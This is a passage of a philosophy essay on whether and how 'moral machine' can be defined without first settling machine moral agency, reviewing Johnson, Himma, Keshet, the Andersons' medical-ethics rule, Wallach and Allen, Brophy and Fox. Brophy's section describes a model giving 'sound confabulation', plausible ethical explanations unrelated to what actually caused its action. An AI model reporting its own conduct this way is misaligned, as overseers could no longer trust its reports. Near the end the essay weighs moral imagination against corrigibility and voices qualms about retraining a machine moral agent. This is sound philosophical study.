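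She could use it without deciding whether machines can be moral agents, so a robot that passes her test has not been shown to be one. A philosopher might try to settle that question by explicating "moral agent" instead, as Floridi and Sanders in effect do. If some machines met the new criteria, the philosopher would have a definite answer about the new concept, but how much it tells us about the old one depends on how similar the two are. Zoologists who say that whales aren't fish don't show that a sailor who calls everything that swims in the sea a fish is wrong, because he uses the word differently.

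### Criteria without a verdict

Suppose we leave the old concept of a moral agent alone and simply define a moral machine as a machine that is one. Let C stand for the criteria of moral agency, whatever they are. Then:

x is a moral machine if and only if x is a machine and x meets C.

Applying this definition requires knowing at least roughly what C is. Whether any machine could meet C is a separate question, and its answer doesn't change the definition.

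Physicists had to define "perpetual motion machine" before they could conclude that there can't be one. In one version, it is a machine that does work forever without drawing on any source of energy. The law of conservation of energy excludes such a machine only because of what the machine would have to do. Mathematicians likewise need to understand "largest prime number" to prove that there isn't one.

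"Moral machine" works the same way in the agency sense. A sceptic can accept the definition and say that nothing will ever meet it. He needs something like it to say what he is denying. So a nominal definition of this kind requires criteria, but not a decision about whether machines can meet them.

This counts against the definition-first view as well. Once we have C, we don't need the phrase "moral machine" to ask whether a machine could meet it. The definition only adds "x is a machine" to C. In the agency sense, then, both questions depend on an account of moral agency, but not on each other.

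The comparison is imperfect, because physicists agree about what perpetual motion is, while philosophers disagree about C. We could define a moral machine as one that meets whatever the correct criteria turn out to be. Such placeholders can be legitimate. Doctors could talk about the cause of a disease, and look for it, before they knew that it was a bacterium. But nobody could use this definition to tell which machines are moral.

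A builder may therefore complain that she learns nothing from the definition. Someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine at least knows that success would mean a wheel that keeps turning and a lamp that stays lit with no energy supplied to them. An engineer asked to build a robot that is a moral agent doesn't know what success would look like.

She is right to complain, but if philosophers decided that machines can be moral agents, she still wouldn't know what to build. For that she needs to know what C contains. If the functionalists are right, she can treat C as a specification of behaviour. If C includes consciousness, she also needs a theory of what produces consciousness and some way to tell whether she has produced it. A negative verdict would help her more, because she could stop work. That is a good reason to want a verdict early, but it doesn't make the verdict part of the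 definition.

A harder objection to answer is that C may already settle whether machines can be moral agents. The only agreed moral agents are adult human beings, so philosophers who look for criteria start with them. They are all alive, have bodies and were once children. Because these features always occur together in the agreed examples, the examples can't show which of them belong in C. Infants are alive and have bodies but are not moral agents, so those two features aren't sufficient for moral agency, but they could still be necessary.

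Suppose someone includes being a living organism in C. He can then conclude, without examining any robots, that no ordinary robot could be a moral agent. The definition of perpetual motion didn't exclude it in this way, and a law of physics was needed to rule it out. With moral agency, choosing the criteria more or less settles the verdict, so there is little point in saying that the definition needs one and not the other. A functionalist can likewise settle the verdict in favor of machines if she picks her criteria by looking at what programs can already do.

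Socrates' requirements for a definition apply to criteria like these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a definition to cover every case, exclude everything else, and explain why the cases are what they are. Euthyphro suggests that the reverent is what all the gods love. Even if that is true of every reverent act, it doesn't explain what makes the act reverent. Similarly, being alive may be common to every moral agent so far without explaining why their actions can be right or wrong. Someone who includes it in C has to say what being alive contributes. If they can, the fact that their criterion excludes every robot is no objection to it.

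## The argument that moral agency must be settled first

Many philosophers who deny that machines can be moral agents explain what they think machines lack. A moral agent, they hold, acts for reasons, and a machine doesn't. Their explanations can be combined into an argument for the agency-first view:

1. In its full sense, "moral" applies to actions and decisions.
2. Only agents act and decide.
3. What makes an action moral includes the agent's reasons for doing it.
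4. Therefore, nobody can say whether a machine is moral without knowing whether it can act for reasons.

Suppose the care robot doesn't tell the nurse about a patient's refusal, and this turns out for the best. A human carer might have kept quiet out of respect for the patient, or to avoid filling in a form. Most people would think better of her in the first case, although the patient's privacy is equally safe in both. If the robot has no reasons, it's hard to see what praising it could express beyond relief that things went well.

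This argument only concerns which question comes first, so someone can accept it and still think that machines can act for reasons. The philosophers who supply its premises mostly want to show that machines are not moral agents, which is a stronger conclusion, and they often claim more than the argument needs.

### Moral or merely reliable

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, defend something close to the first premise. They object that "ethical" changes its meaning between the levels of Moor's scale. Formosa and Ryan apply the word to a kettle, where it means that the kettle can hurt or benefit people, as any machine can, and to a cash machine, where it means little more than "reliable". Nobody calls a kettle ethical for heating water, and Sison and Redín think calling a cash machine honest is like a child calling a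 favourite doll good.

In their view, moral judgements are about an agent as a whole. Someone can be good at chess and bad at everything else, but a morally good person isn't good in only one area of life. They therefore reject Moor's comparison between ethics and chess, and deny that a machine with expertise in a single domain could be a moral agent. They seem to confuse being a morally good agent with being a moral agent. A man who is scrupulous at work but cruel at home is a moral agent in both places, even though he isn't a good man.

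Johnson's 2006 article *Computer systems* provides much of the support for the second premise but casts doubt on the first. She thinks the debate forces people to call computers either moral agents or irrelevant to morality, and she prefers to call them moral entities. Suppose soldiers bury a landmine during a battle, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. Nobody meant to kill that child, but someone designed the mine to explode under a certain weight and someone else chose where to bury it, so Johnson thinks it's a mistake to regard the mine as morally neutral, like a natural object. She wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the user and the mine.

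Anyone who agrees with her can call the mine morally bad without thinking it did wrong. The first premise is therefore defensible only if being moral in the "full sense" means being able to act rightly or wrongly. But then the premise is close to a definition of the agency sense, and an engineer who uses "moral machine" in the design sense can ignore it.

### Conditions for acting

Johnson draws on what she calls the standard account of action. For behaviour to count as an action that we can judge morally, it has to meet five conditions:

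1. The agent has an internal state that consists of beliefs, desires and other intentional states, including an intending to act. Together they constitute a reason for acting.
2. There is an outward event, such as a movement of the agent's body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an outward effect.
5. The effect is on a patient, which here means anyone whom the action can harm or help.

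Johnson thinks computers can meet the last four conditions. For example, a change inside a computer can cause it to send a signal that turns off someone's life-support machine. But she thinks computers fail the first condition, because they have no mental states. Even if we could think of some of their internal states as mental, she says, none would be an intending to act.

Johnson gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both think she is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and can see a gun. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Johnson explains the difference by saying that John freely formed an intending to act. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thinks that morality and accountability make no sense without it.

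Some computer systems are not deterministic either, so their defenders may claim the same freedom for them. Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether these systems are undetermined in the way that matters morally. That is a reason to suspend judgement, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe note that she seems to assume a libertarian theory of free will, on which earlier causes don't determine free choices. One well-known objection to such theories is that if nothing about John explains why he formed the intending and Jack didn't, the shooting looks like a matter of luck. Behdadi and Munthe add that engineers might be able to build the mysterious element into a machine.

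Himma leaves more room for machines. In 2009 he defined a moral agent, in a passage Behdadi and Munthe quote, as an agent that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases. To choose freely, a being must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry doesn't freely choose what he does next.

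To understand moral rules, a moral agent needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice the facts that make a principle relevant, such as someone pointing a loaded gun at another person's head. And it must get obvious cases right, since anyone who understands the rule against murder can tell that it prohibits setting fire to people.

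Himma's definition doesn't mention consciousness, but he thinks it reasonable to suppose that each of these capacities presupposes it. He also thinks it is rational to praise or blame only beings that can feel things like pride and shame. But Behdadi and Munthe report that he believes a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and enough like a human being.

If Johnson is right, the agency-first view doesn't require anyone to wait, because we already know that no machine is moral in the full sense. But if Himma is right, an engineer may have to wait until somebody can tell which machines are conscious.

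### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) makes a similar case about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and then another procedure picks one. The procedure may always take the most probable token or draw one at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often.

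Suppose we ask a model whether to report the patient's refusal, and it gives "report" a probability of 70 per cent and "wait" 30 per cent. If we ask a hundred times and each answer is drawn at random from those probabilities, we can expect about seventy answers of "report" and thirty of "wait". It may look as if the model decides again each time.

Keshet denies that this is choice. Randomness makes an output harder to predict, but it doesn't give the output an author. He argues that only a being that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible, and that commitment requires two things:

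- Intrinsic intentionality: the being's thoughts are about something for the being itself. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature isn't mistaken but faulty, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it.
- Self-attributed action: the being can take what it does as its own. Someone who promises to visit a friend can later recognize that she kept her word, or that she broke it.

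Keshet thinks language models can't reconcile their conflicting moral claims or treat any of them as binding. For example, a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking one in another.

He is surely right that drawing at random isn't choosing, but his case can't depend on sampling, because he would still deny that the model chose if we set it always to take the most probable token. His case depends on whether anything the model writes has meaning for it, and most of his evidence that nothing does comes from how such models work. They learn to predict the next token in human-written text, and he thinks this teaches them how words go together but not what they mean. He says models that also take in images or sound still rely too much on text. He adds that "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several answers,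 typically select an answer by its likelihood, its consistency with the others or an external score, without recognizing any answer as better supported by reasons.

His account of training is incomplete. He says that sampling plays no part in it, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they sample answers from a model, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers therefore train the model on more than the statistics of human writing, though this doesn't show that it understands its answers.

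A bigger difficulty is that two descriptions of the same event can both be true. A neuroscientist might describe a nurse's decision entirely in terms of neurons, and the nurse would still have had her reasons. Keshet therefore has to show that no description in terms of reasons fits the model, not just that a statistical one does. He considers the objection that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so that a system with the right organization would have real beliefs. He answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But the objection is also about what happens between input and output, and on that point he mostly repeats that organization isn't enough.

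Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility. He accepts that we can judge a model's outputs by moral standards. Someone who thinks a being can do wrong without being responsible for it could accept his conclusion and still leave open whether a language model does wrong.

### Whose doing it is

Even if a machine seems to act, its makers may be the ones really acting. Johnson imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them. It learns from its attempts, and in time neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson still thinks the program is not an actor on its own. It learns as its designer programmed it to, and the designer and user are taking risks with something they don't fully understand. In her view, the designer, user and program act together.

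Sison and Redín argue more generally that a machine gets its power, instructions and goal from outside. In their view, it can work out the best means to that goal but can't choose a different goal.

Thomas Powers pointed out in 2013 that other people shape children too. In a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, he compares a child's inherited DNA to software and hardware, and says that we could represent its upbringing as a set of instructions from outside. If such influence stops a being from originating its actions, no child ever becomes a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that if we relax the requirement enough to include human beings, it will be difficult to keep all machines out.

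Johnson's side could reply that parents influence their children without designing them. A couple can't make their daughter keep secrets the way a programmer can write a rule against disclosing medical records. This difference is real, but it matters less for programs that learn. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, whom Behdadi and Munthe also quote, accept that a program might change until nobody could discern its designer's original intentions in it, but they insist that the designer would still be responsible. They may be right, but the designer's responsibility doesn't settle whether the program acts, since a man who trains his son to steal shares the blame for thefts that the son still commits.

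Sison and Redín instead reply that living things have a source of movement within themselves. A single-celled organism looks for food without prompting, while a machine's activity always starts outside it. Following Aristotle, they call this source the soul, and they admit that nobody can verify it empirically. They also hold that everything human beings do is ultimately for the sake of flourishing, an end that nobody seems to have chosen. If having a goal we didn't choose prevented us from acting, nobody could act. They could say that people have to work out for themselves what flourishing involves, whereas a robot's instructions leave it much less to work out. But that is a difference of degree, and engineers could reduce it.

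Gudmunsen (2023) takes a position between the two sides in *Artificial Moral Agency*, arguing that designed systems generally can't be responsible for what they do because they aren't autonomous, but that some kinds of design may be able to produce autonomous agents. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to get artificial moral agents is to let them evolve. If this is right, then to tell whether a machine can act, we need to know how its makers designed it and how much of its behavior they left open, not just that somebody made it.

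### The right thing for the right reasons

Sison and Redín support the third premise with Aristotle's distinction between producing (*poiesis*) and acting (*praxis*). Someone who produces something aims at a result separate from the activity, as a carpenter aims at a chair, and we judge the work by the result. It doesn't much matter whether a good chair was made by hand or in a factory. Acting has no such separate product, and we judge it partly by how and why the person acts. Giving money to the poor as a publicity stunt isn't generous, even though the poor get the same money.

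Sison and Redín hold that an act is good only if what the agent does, the intention and the circumstances are all good. They classify what computers and robots do as production rather than action. That seems fair for a robot that assembles chairs, but a robot that keeps a lonely patient company doesn't make anything. To show that this robot isn't acting, they must rely on their claim that machines lack will and understanding, which their opponents dispute.

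Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. According to Behdadi and Munthe, they argue that even if a robot's moral decisions matched or surpassed a human's, the robot could not make them for the right reasons. It would lack consciousness, practical wisdom and the intuitions needed for wide reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles, their judgements about cases and their other beliefs until they fit together. Behdadi and Munthe object that it begs the question to assume, without independent support, that no machine could have practical wisdom, but they find the appeal to consciousness harder to dismiss.

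In a 2021 paper, Carissa Véliz suggests why consciousness might matter by comparing algorithms to "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. As Sison and Redín report her argument, a being must be able to feel to value anything, and must be able to value things to act for moral reasons. A zombie nurse would say all the right things about her patient's privacy, but she wouldn't care about it because she can't feel anything.

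The step from feeling to valuing is open to doubt. People value their health for years while rarely feeling anything about it. Véliz could say that they would feel something if they were about to lose it. But a functionalist could answer that what matters is how they would respond, for example by seeing a doctor, and that a machine could respond in similar ways. Semler argues that a being without consciousness could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and even have moral understanding. This is compatible with the agency-first argument, because Semler could accept that we must find out whether machines can act for reasons before calling any of them moral, and then answer that in principle they can.

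Anderson and Anderson, who have built a system that applies an ethical principle, reject the third premise itself. In a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, they distinguish doing the morally correct action from being morally responsible for it. Responsibility requires intentionality and some sort of free will, but they think acting correctly requires neither. A machine only has to do what we would consider correct and be able to justify it by citing an acceptable principle that it is following.

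Sison and Redín disagree because they hold that whether behaviour is morally correct always depends on the agent's intention and the circumstances. Behdadi and Munthe see a problem with the Andersons' distinction. We normally think that a wrong action belongs to the agent that is its source. If a machine could do wrong without the wrong being its own, the wrong might belong to nobody, which is one form of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

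The Andersons are at least right that a correct action doesn't require a good reason. The carer who kept quiet to avoid the paperwork did the right thing, though she deserves no credit for it. And a nurse who carelessly lets a secret slip does wrong without acting for a bad reason. But both, unlike a thermostat, were able to take the patient's wishes as a reason. We can therefore replace the third premise with a more plausible one: an action can be right or wrong only if whoever does it is able to act for moral reasons, whether or not they do so this time. Himma's definition fits this version well because it consists of capacities.

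A talk in the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* (2023) separated moral agents that are genuine sources of moral actions from those that can also bear responsibility for them. A machine that met the Andersons' standard would not be responsible, but they might say it was still a source of moral actions. Citing a principle doesn't show this, because a notice on a wall can cite the fire regulations. The Andersons' machine does more, since its principle determines its actions. But the revised premise requires the machine to act for moral reasons, and defenders of that premise will say that a principle can determine a machine's actions without being its reason for acting.

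### Treating machines as if they had minds

The agency-first view would be easier to apply if we could easily tell whether a machine acts for reasons. We can't observe other people's beliefs or desires directly, so we ascribe them on the basis of what people say and do. Linda Johansson argued in 2010 that we should treat machines the same way. As Behdadi and Munthe summarize her argument, moral agency may well require beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness, but we should treat anything that shows the usual signs of them as if it had them. A machine that behaved like a moral agent would then count as one in practice.

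Johansson thus keeps the standard view's requirements and changes only how we check them. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, rejects the requirement of internal states for moral agency altogether, because nobody can observe other minds, and adopts a functionalist account instead.

Johnson objects to speaking "as if" computers had mental states, because she thinks this stretches the word "mental" and makes moral agency less clear. Her objection works against people who use the word metaphorically, but Johansson can use it literally and say that the only dispute is about evidence. Keshet objects that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict what it will do, but doesn't show that it has any. Johansson could reply that the same is true of our neighbours, and we don't hesitate to say that they have beliefs.

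Gudmunsen considers two replies to the claim that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency because we recognize moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. The first is that we can reasonably think we do know that other people are conscious. The second is that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. For example, a painting is a genuine Vermeer only if Vermeer painted it, even if no expert can tell. Gudmunsen thinks the argument avoids both replies if it claims only that we don't know whether non-humans are conscious. But this doesn't obviously answer the second reply, because not knowing whether an octopus is conscious doesn't show that something could be a moral agent without being conscious.

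The signs are also better evidence in human beings than in machines. When a neighbour says that she kept a secret out of respect, we have some reason to believe her, because she is made much as we are and we know what it's like to mean such a thing. A language model trained on human writing may produce the same sentence whether or not it respects anyone. Keshet makes a similar point about models that generate moral arguments. A language model could still have reasons, but we would need better evidence than its saying so.

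Behdadi and Munthe suggest that when we are unsure whether something is a moral agent, it's better to treat it as one by mistake than to exclude a real one. Whether this is right depends on what treating something as a moral agent involves. A mistake may do little harm if it means listening when a robot objects to an order, but it could be serious if it lets a manufacturer blame the robot for a patient's injury.

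If Johansson is right, we can watch what a machine does to decide whether it acts for reasons, but we still have to decide that before we call it moral in the full sense.

### Which moral machines have to wait

Even if we grant the premises, with the third one revised, they don't establish moral agency, because a dog can act for reasons without being a moral agent. The defender has to specify that the reasons are moral ones and add that whatever can act for moral reasons is a moral agent.

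Even then, the argument does not establish the agency-first view. We can say what a moral machine in the full sense would have to do without knowing whether one could exist, just as we can with a perpetual motion machine. We need to settle whether one could exist only before calling any particular machine moral in this sense.

This restriction applies to the agency sense of "moral" and to the good-agent sense, in which we also need to know that the machine usually acts for good reasons. Even the sceptic could call the care robot moral in the effects sense or the design sense.

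The sensitivity sense is ambiguous, like the daughter's remark that the robot respects her mother's wishes. If sensitivity means acting for the sake of those wishes, defining it also has to wait until moral agency is settled. If it only means including them in a calculation, an engineer can test for it now. Sison and Redín would say that such a robot is just following an algorithm, and that having ethical rules shouldn't change how we regard its behaviour. But the rules matter to the patient, because if the engineer removed privacy from the calculation, the robot would start telling the nurse things it used to withhold. If Sison and Redín still object to calling the robot moral, the engineer could call it "privacy-sensitive" without changing her test.

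## Definitions that leave moral agency undecided

The engineer avoids an argument about the word "moral" by calling her robot "privacy-sensitive". Others in machine ethics keep the word. They define it by what a machine must contain, do or be able to explain, and try not to rely on any claim that the machine is a moral agent.

### Taking harm into account

Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* began with the practical question of how to make the kinds of machines that engineers were already building morally better. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the book, Allen says that he and Wallach "didn't want to prejudge any questions about the nature of morality", including who or what has it. He thinks that people with rival moral theories still agree about a good deal in practice, for instance that anyone we harm has at least a provisional claim against us. But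 he says that most machines whose decisions harm people have no means of taking the harm into account.

Wallach and Allen place machines on two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy increases as a machine works with less human oversight, in more open surroundings and with more options. Ethical sensitivity is the ability to detect what is ethically relevant in a situation and respond to it. A machine can have either without much of the other. A bank's computer that approves card payments unsupervised has some autonomy, but probably nothing in its program represents how a refusal affects a stranded customer. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas and leaves every decision to them is ethically sensitive but has hardly any autonomy.

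A machine has operational morality when its designers and programmers have largely decided which of its actions are acceptable. This works in fairly closed surroundings, where designers can foresee the situations the machine will meet and specify the right response to each. A machine has functional morality when it has some built-in capacity for moral reasoning or decision-making, which it needs in more open surroundings. Allen doesn't intend a sharp boundary between the two.

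The care robot has operational morality if its makers decide in advance which refusals it reports, and functional morality if the robot itself weighs the danger of a refusal against the patient's privacy. Designers can manage with a fixed rule while the robot only hands out tablets, but they can't list every situation in advance once it also has to deal with visitors, falls and family quarrels.

Allen thinks functional morality includes noticing how people react. If the robot's action makes the patient angry or sad, the robot should reassess it, though it needn't always change course. This requires the robot to detect sadness but not to feel it. He sees a danger in robots that respond to a sad face by looking sad, because people may credit them with more understanding than they have.

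He calls this kind of morality "functional" mainly to acknowledge that it may fall short of human moral agency, and he regards it as an open question whether machines' abilities have any limits. His definitions don't depend on the answer. But the scheme as a whole is less neutral, because its highest level is full moral agency. If a machine could reach that level just by gaining autonomy and sensitivity, the functionalists would be right. A defender of the standard view would say that a machine could have any amount of both and still lack consciousness. Removing the highest level avoids this dispute without affecting the other two levels.

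Allen also compares artificial moral agents to artificial sweeteners, which aren't the same as sugars. But artificial sweeteners do sweeten, so the comparison fits the debate about machines in a way he may not have intended. The two sides disagree about whether "moral agent" is a term like "sugar", which applies to a thing because of what it is, or like "sweetener", which applies because of what it does.

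### A correct act and a principle

The Andersons' criterion requires more than a capacity. The machine must act correctly and be able to justify the act by an acceptable principle it is following. A robot with functional morality could therefore fail the criterion by weighing considerations badly. A robot that always did the right thing would also fail if it could cite no principle for what it did.

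Their medical system shows how a machine might acquire a principle. Anderson describes it in *MedEthEx* as an adviser for health care workers facing ethical dilemmas. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a conversation between the Andersons and two philosophers, explains how it handles one common dilemma. A competent adult has refused a health care worker's recommended treatment, and the worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

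Three duties bear on the choice: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm) and beneficence (doing good). The system takes a score for each, from −2 (a serious violation) through 0 (neither satisfied nor violated) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction). The system derived the rule that turns these scores into advice. The Andersons gave it cases in which the right answer was clear, and it used inductive logic to find a rule that fitted them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that the dilemma allows 18 combinations of the duties, and that the system needed only four training cases to produce a rule covering the rest.

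Under the rule, the worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

Suppose a man with an ear infection refuses an antibiotic because he has confused it with a drug that once made him ill. Without it, he will probably lose some of his hearing. We might score accepting his refusal at +1 for autonomy, since the decision is his but rests on a mistake, −1 for nonmaleficence and −2 for beneficence. If only +2 counts as full autonomy, his refusal is not fully autonomous. Accepting it would also violate nonmaleficence, so the worker should try again. The advice may change if we alter the details (all the scores are only for illustration):

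| Why he refuses, and what he risks | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses the drugs; may lose some hearing | +1 | −1 | −2 | Challenge |
| Confuses the drugs; misses a large benefit but suffers no harm | +1 | 0 | −2 | Challenge |
| Confuses the drugs; misses a small benefit | +1 | 0 | −1 | Accept |
| Has a settled religious objection and knows the risk; may lose some hearing | +2 | −1 | −2 | Accept |

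A score of −1 for nonmaleficence is enough to justify a challenge, unlike the same score for beneficence. The rule treats harming someone as worse than failing to help, a view the philosopher W. D. Ross also held. The Andersons take this as support for their method, which they based on John Rawls's version of reflective equilibrium, according to *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* in Philosophy Now.

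The last row is more awkward for them. Susan Anderson holds, like Ross, that no duty is absolute, because another duty may be stronger on a particular occasion. But if the rule gives the only grounds for a challenge, no amount of harm can justify challenging a fully autonomous refusal, which makes autonomy absolute, at least in this dilemma. That is easier to accept here than elsewhere, since the worker is only deciding whether to raise the matter again, and nobody is proposing to treat the man by force.

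Much of the moral judgement also happens before the rule is applied. Somebody has to judge that confusing two drugs makes a refusal less than fully autonomous, and how much less. If the health care worker supplies the scores, the system has not detected anything, just as the care robot doesn't detect danger if a nurse types it into a form. The medical system also recommends acts without performing them, so it doesn't meet the Andersons' criterion on its own. A robot could meet it by acting on such a rule. Anderson and Anderson claim that, at least in a limited domain, a machine can derive a principle from correct judgements and use it to guide its own behaviour.

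None of this requires the machine to be a moral agent. The Andersons are trying to build what Moor calls explicit ethical agents. Susan Anderson says we needn't worry about respecting machines' autonomy until they show the qualities of full ethical agents. She doesn't say that machines will never show these qualities.

### Explanations after the event

Nobody can read a rule like that off a large language model. Michael Anderson says it is difficult to see how we could ever guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn in a black-box fashion from data that nobody has vetted. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, accepts that such systems are opaque and proposes to judge them by what people can observe. He describes them as "simulating moral agency" and assumes that they have no moral agency, genuine understanding or human-like intentions. He evaluates them by ten criteria:

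- Moral concordance: the system's behaviour fits widely accepted moral principles and norms.
- Context sensitivity: it notices what is morally relevant in a particular situation and adjusts to it.
- Normative integrity: it keeps to a defined set of values across situations and resists biases in its data.
- Metaethical awareness: it acknowledges reasonable moral disagreement and the limits of its own knowledge.
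- Systemic resilience: it keeps behaving well under attack, under stress or when it receives unexpected inputs.
- Trustworthiness: people are justified in relying on it, given how it does on the other criteria.
- Corrigibility: people can reliably correct, update or retrain it.
- Partial transparency: it gives useful insight into how it reached a decision, even if its inner workings remain opaque.
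- Functional autonomy: it can carry out morally important tasks without constant oversight.
- Moral imagination: it finds sound responses to new dilemmas and, ideally, criticizes flawed norms.

Brophy's partial transparency is a weaker requirement than the Andersons' demand for a justification. He imagines a driverless city bus, run by a language model, whose brakes fail. It can swerve left into five students or right into a woman with an infant. Afterwards the model might explain that it had identified five people on the left and two on the right, and that its priority was to minimize casualties. Brophy calls such an explanation a "sound confabulation" because it gives a good ethical argument for what the system did, though it may have had little to do with the actual cause.

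The Andersons' machine has to cite a principle it is following, so someone who hears the principle can predict what the machine will do next time. A passenger can't predict what the bus will do from its explanation. If the bus actually swerved because of a shadow on the road, it may hit the larger group tomorrow and produce an equally good argument for that. Brophy says these explanations help engineers find faults, but an engineer who trusted this one would look in the wrong place.

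He defends them partly by citing psychological research suggesting that people also make moral judgements first and find reasons later. No doubt they often do, but when we learn that a colleague's stated reason had nothing to do with her decision, we usually think less of the explanation, however well she argued.

The criteria can also conflict. To illustrate moral imagination, Brophy uses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although his society has taught him that this is wrong. A system trained on that society's writings might condemn Huck, and Brophy would like it to overcome that training. But if the same society could correct the system through feedback, a corrigible system would soon condemn Huck again. Brophy doesn't explain whether moral imagination or corrigibility should take priority.

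Brophy also doesn't say how well a system must do on each criterion to pass. He presents the criteria as ideals and admits that some are hard to measure. The criteria are better for comparing two systems, or finding a system's weaknesses, than for sorting machines into moral and non-moral. Someone still has to choose the values that a system should keep to. Brophy gives the example of Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses to train its models on written principles, though he thinks such approaches can be inflexible.

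Brophy assumes that language models lack moral agency, but his criteria don't depend on that assumption. If a language model turned out to be a moral agent, we could still test its resilience or its sensitivity to context in the same way. We might have qualms about corrigibility, because retraining a moral agent whenever we dislike its judgements is harder to defend than updating a tool.

### A definition with the content left out

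Brophy's criteria say a lot about what a moral machine should be like without drawing a line between machines that are moral and machines that aren't. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, draws the line in two conditions but says very little about what they contain. For Fox, a machine is a program that turns an input into an output. It is moral if and only if:

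1. it computes its outputs in a morally responsible way; and
2. every output it gives leads to a morally responsible action.

The first condition is about how the program works. Fox's example of a program that fails it is one that needs a data centre the size of the earth. The second condition is about what the program produces, and a single irresponsible output is enough to disqualify a machine.

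Fox claims only that the structure of this definition is close enough to that of the right definition for his purpose. He wants to know whether a general procedure could take any program and determine whether it is moral.

Rice's theorem, a well-known result in the theory of computation, seems to rule this out. A trait is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The theorem implies that if some programs have a semantic trait and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the trait.

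Fox thinks that being moral isn't a semantic property of a program, because speed matters. He describes a driverless bus full of schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. If the program takes too long to decide, the bus goes over the cliff. One such failure might be forgivable, but a program that was too slow in almost every emergency would not be moral, even if its eventual answers were good.

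He therefore conjectures that there is some computable limit, t(n), on the number of steps a moral machine may take over an input of length n. Suppose he is right, and let M be a moral machine. We can write another program, N, that runs a pointless loop for more than t(n) steps and then does whatever M does. N gives the same outputs as M, but it is too slow to be moral. Being moral is therefore not a semantic trait, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

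This doesn't prove that a general procedure exists. Fox shows that some non-semantic traits are also undecidable, and he thinks the question will stay open until someone defines the terms more precisely. But given a plausible assumption, he has learned something about moral machines without saying what morality requires or whether machines can be moral agents.

But the structure fits too many things. Fox also uses it to define a contained machine, one that doesn't leak dangerous information. Such a machine must compute its outputs without leaking any of that information, and no output may contain or lead to a leak. We could define a lawful or polite machine the same way. Only the phrase "morally responsible" makes this a definition of a *moral* machine, and Fox leaves that phrase undefined. He has therefore given us the form of a definition, and anyone who wants to apply it to the care robot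 still has to decide what "morally responsible" means.

### Whether "decide" and "justify" bring agency back

Sison and Redín might say that all these accounts only look neutral. Deciding is what agents do, and justifying an action means answering for it. A definition that requires a machine to do either presupposes that the machine is an agent, and perhaps a moral one.

We can test whether a definition leaves moral agency undecided by replacing each disputed word with one the sceptic accepts, then checking whether the definition still picks out the same machines. Allen more or less does this for "decide". He says that whether or not machines really make decisions, they select among options that have moral consequences, with no human directly overseeing them. A sceptic can agree that the care robot selects one of two outputs.

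A definition of "moral machine" can also include the word "autonomy" and leave moral agency undecided. In philosophy, autonomy often means governing oneself by principles that one accepts, and many defenders of the standard view think that moral agents need it. Formosa and Ryan instead use the word as computer scientists do, for a machine's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without human input at the time. Brophy likewise says that functional autonomy doesn't imply free will.

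"Justify" is harder to define without deciding whether machines can be moral agents. When a nurse justifies keeping a secret, she gives her reasons to someone entitled to ask for them, and she stands by them. The Andersons' criterion doesn't require all of this. We can say that the robot displays the principle that determined its action, and that people do the justifying when they judge whether the principle is acceptable. For Brophy's systems, we would have to say only that they produce a good argument for what they did. Brophy is content with this because he treats justification as a performance that the public can assess. He considers the objection that this is "moral fakery", like an actor playing a virtuous character, and accepts the comparison, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do.

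The hardest word to replace is "correct". Anyone who thinks acting rightly requires the ability to act for moral reasons, and doubts the robot has that ability, can't say the robot acted correctly in the moral sense. They could say it did what would have been right for a nurse, but that isn't always what we want from a robot. A nurse might rightly tell the patient, "I'm worried about you." A robot that can't worry would deceive the patient by saying the same thing.

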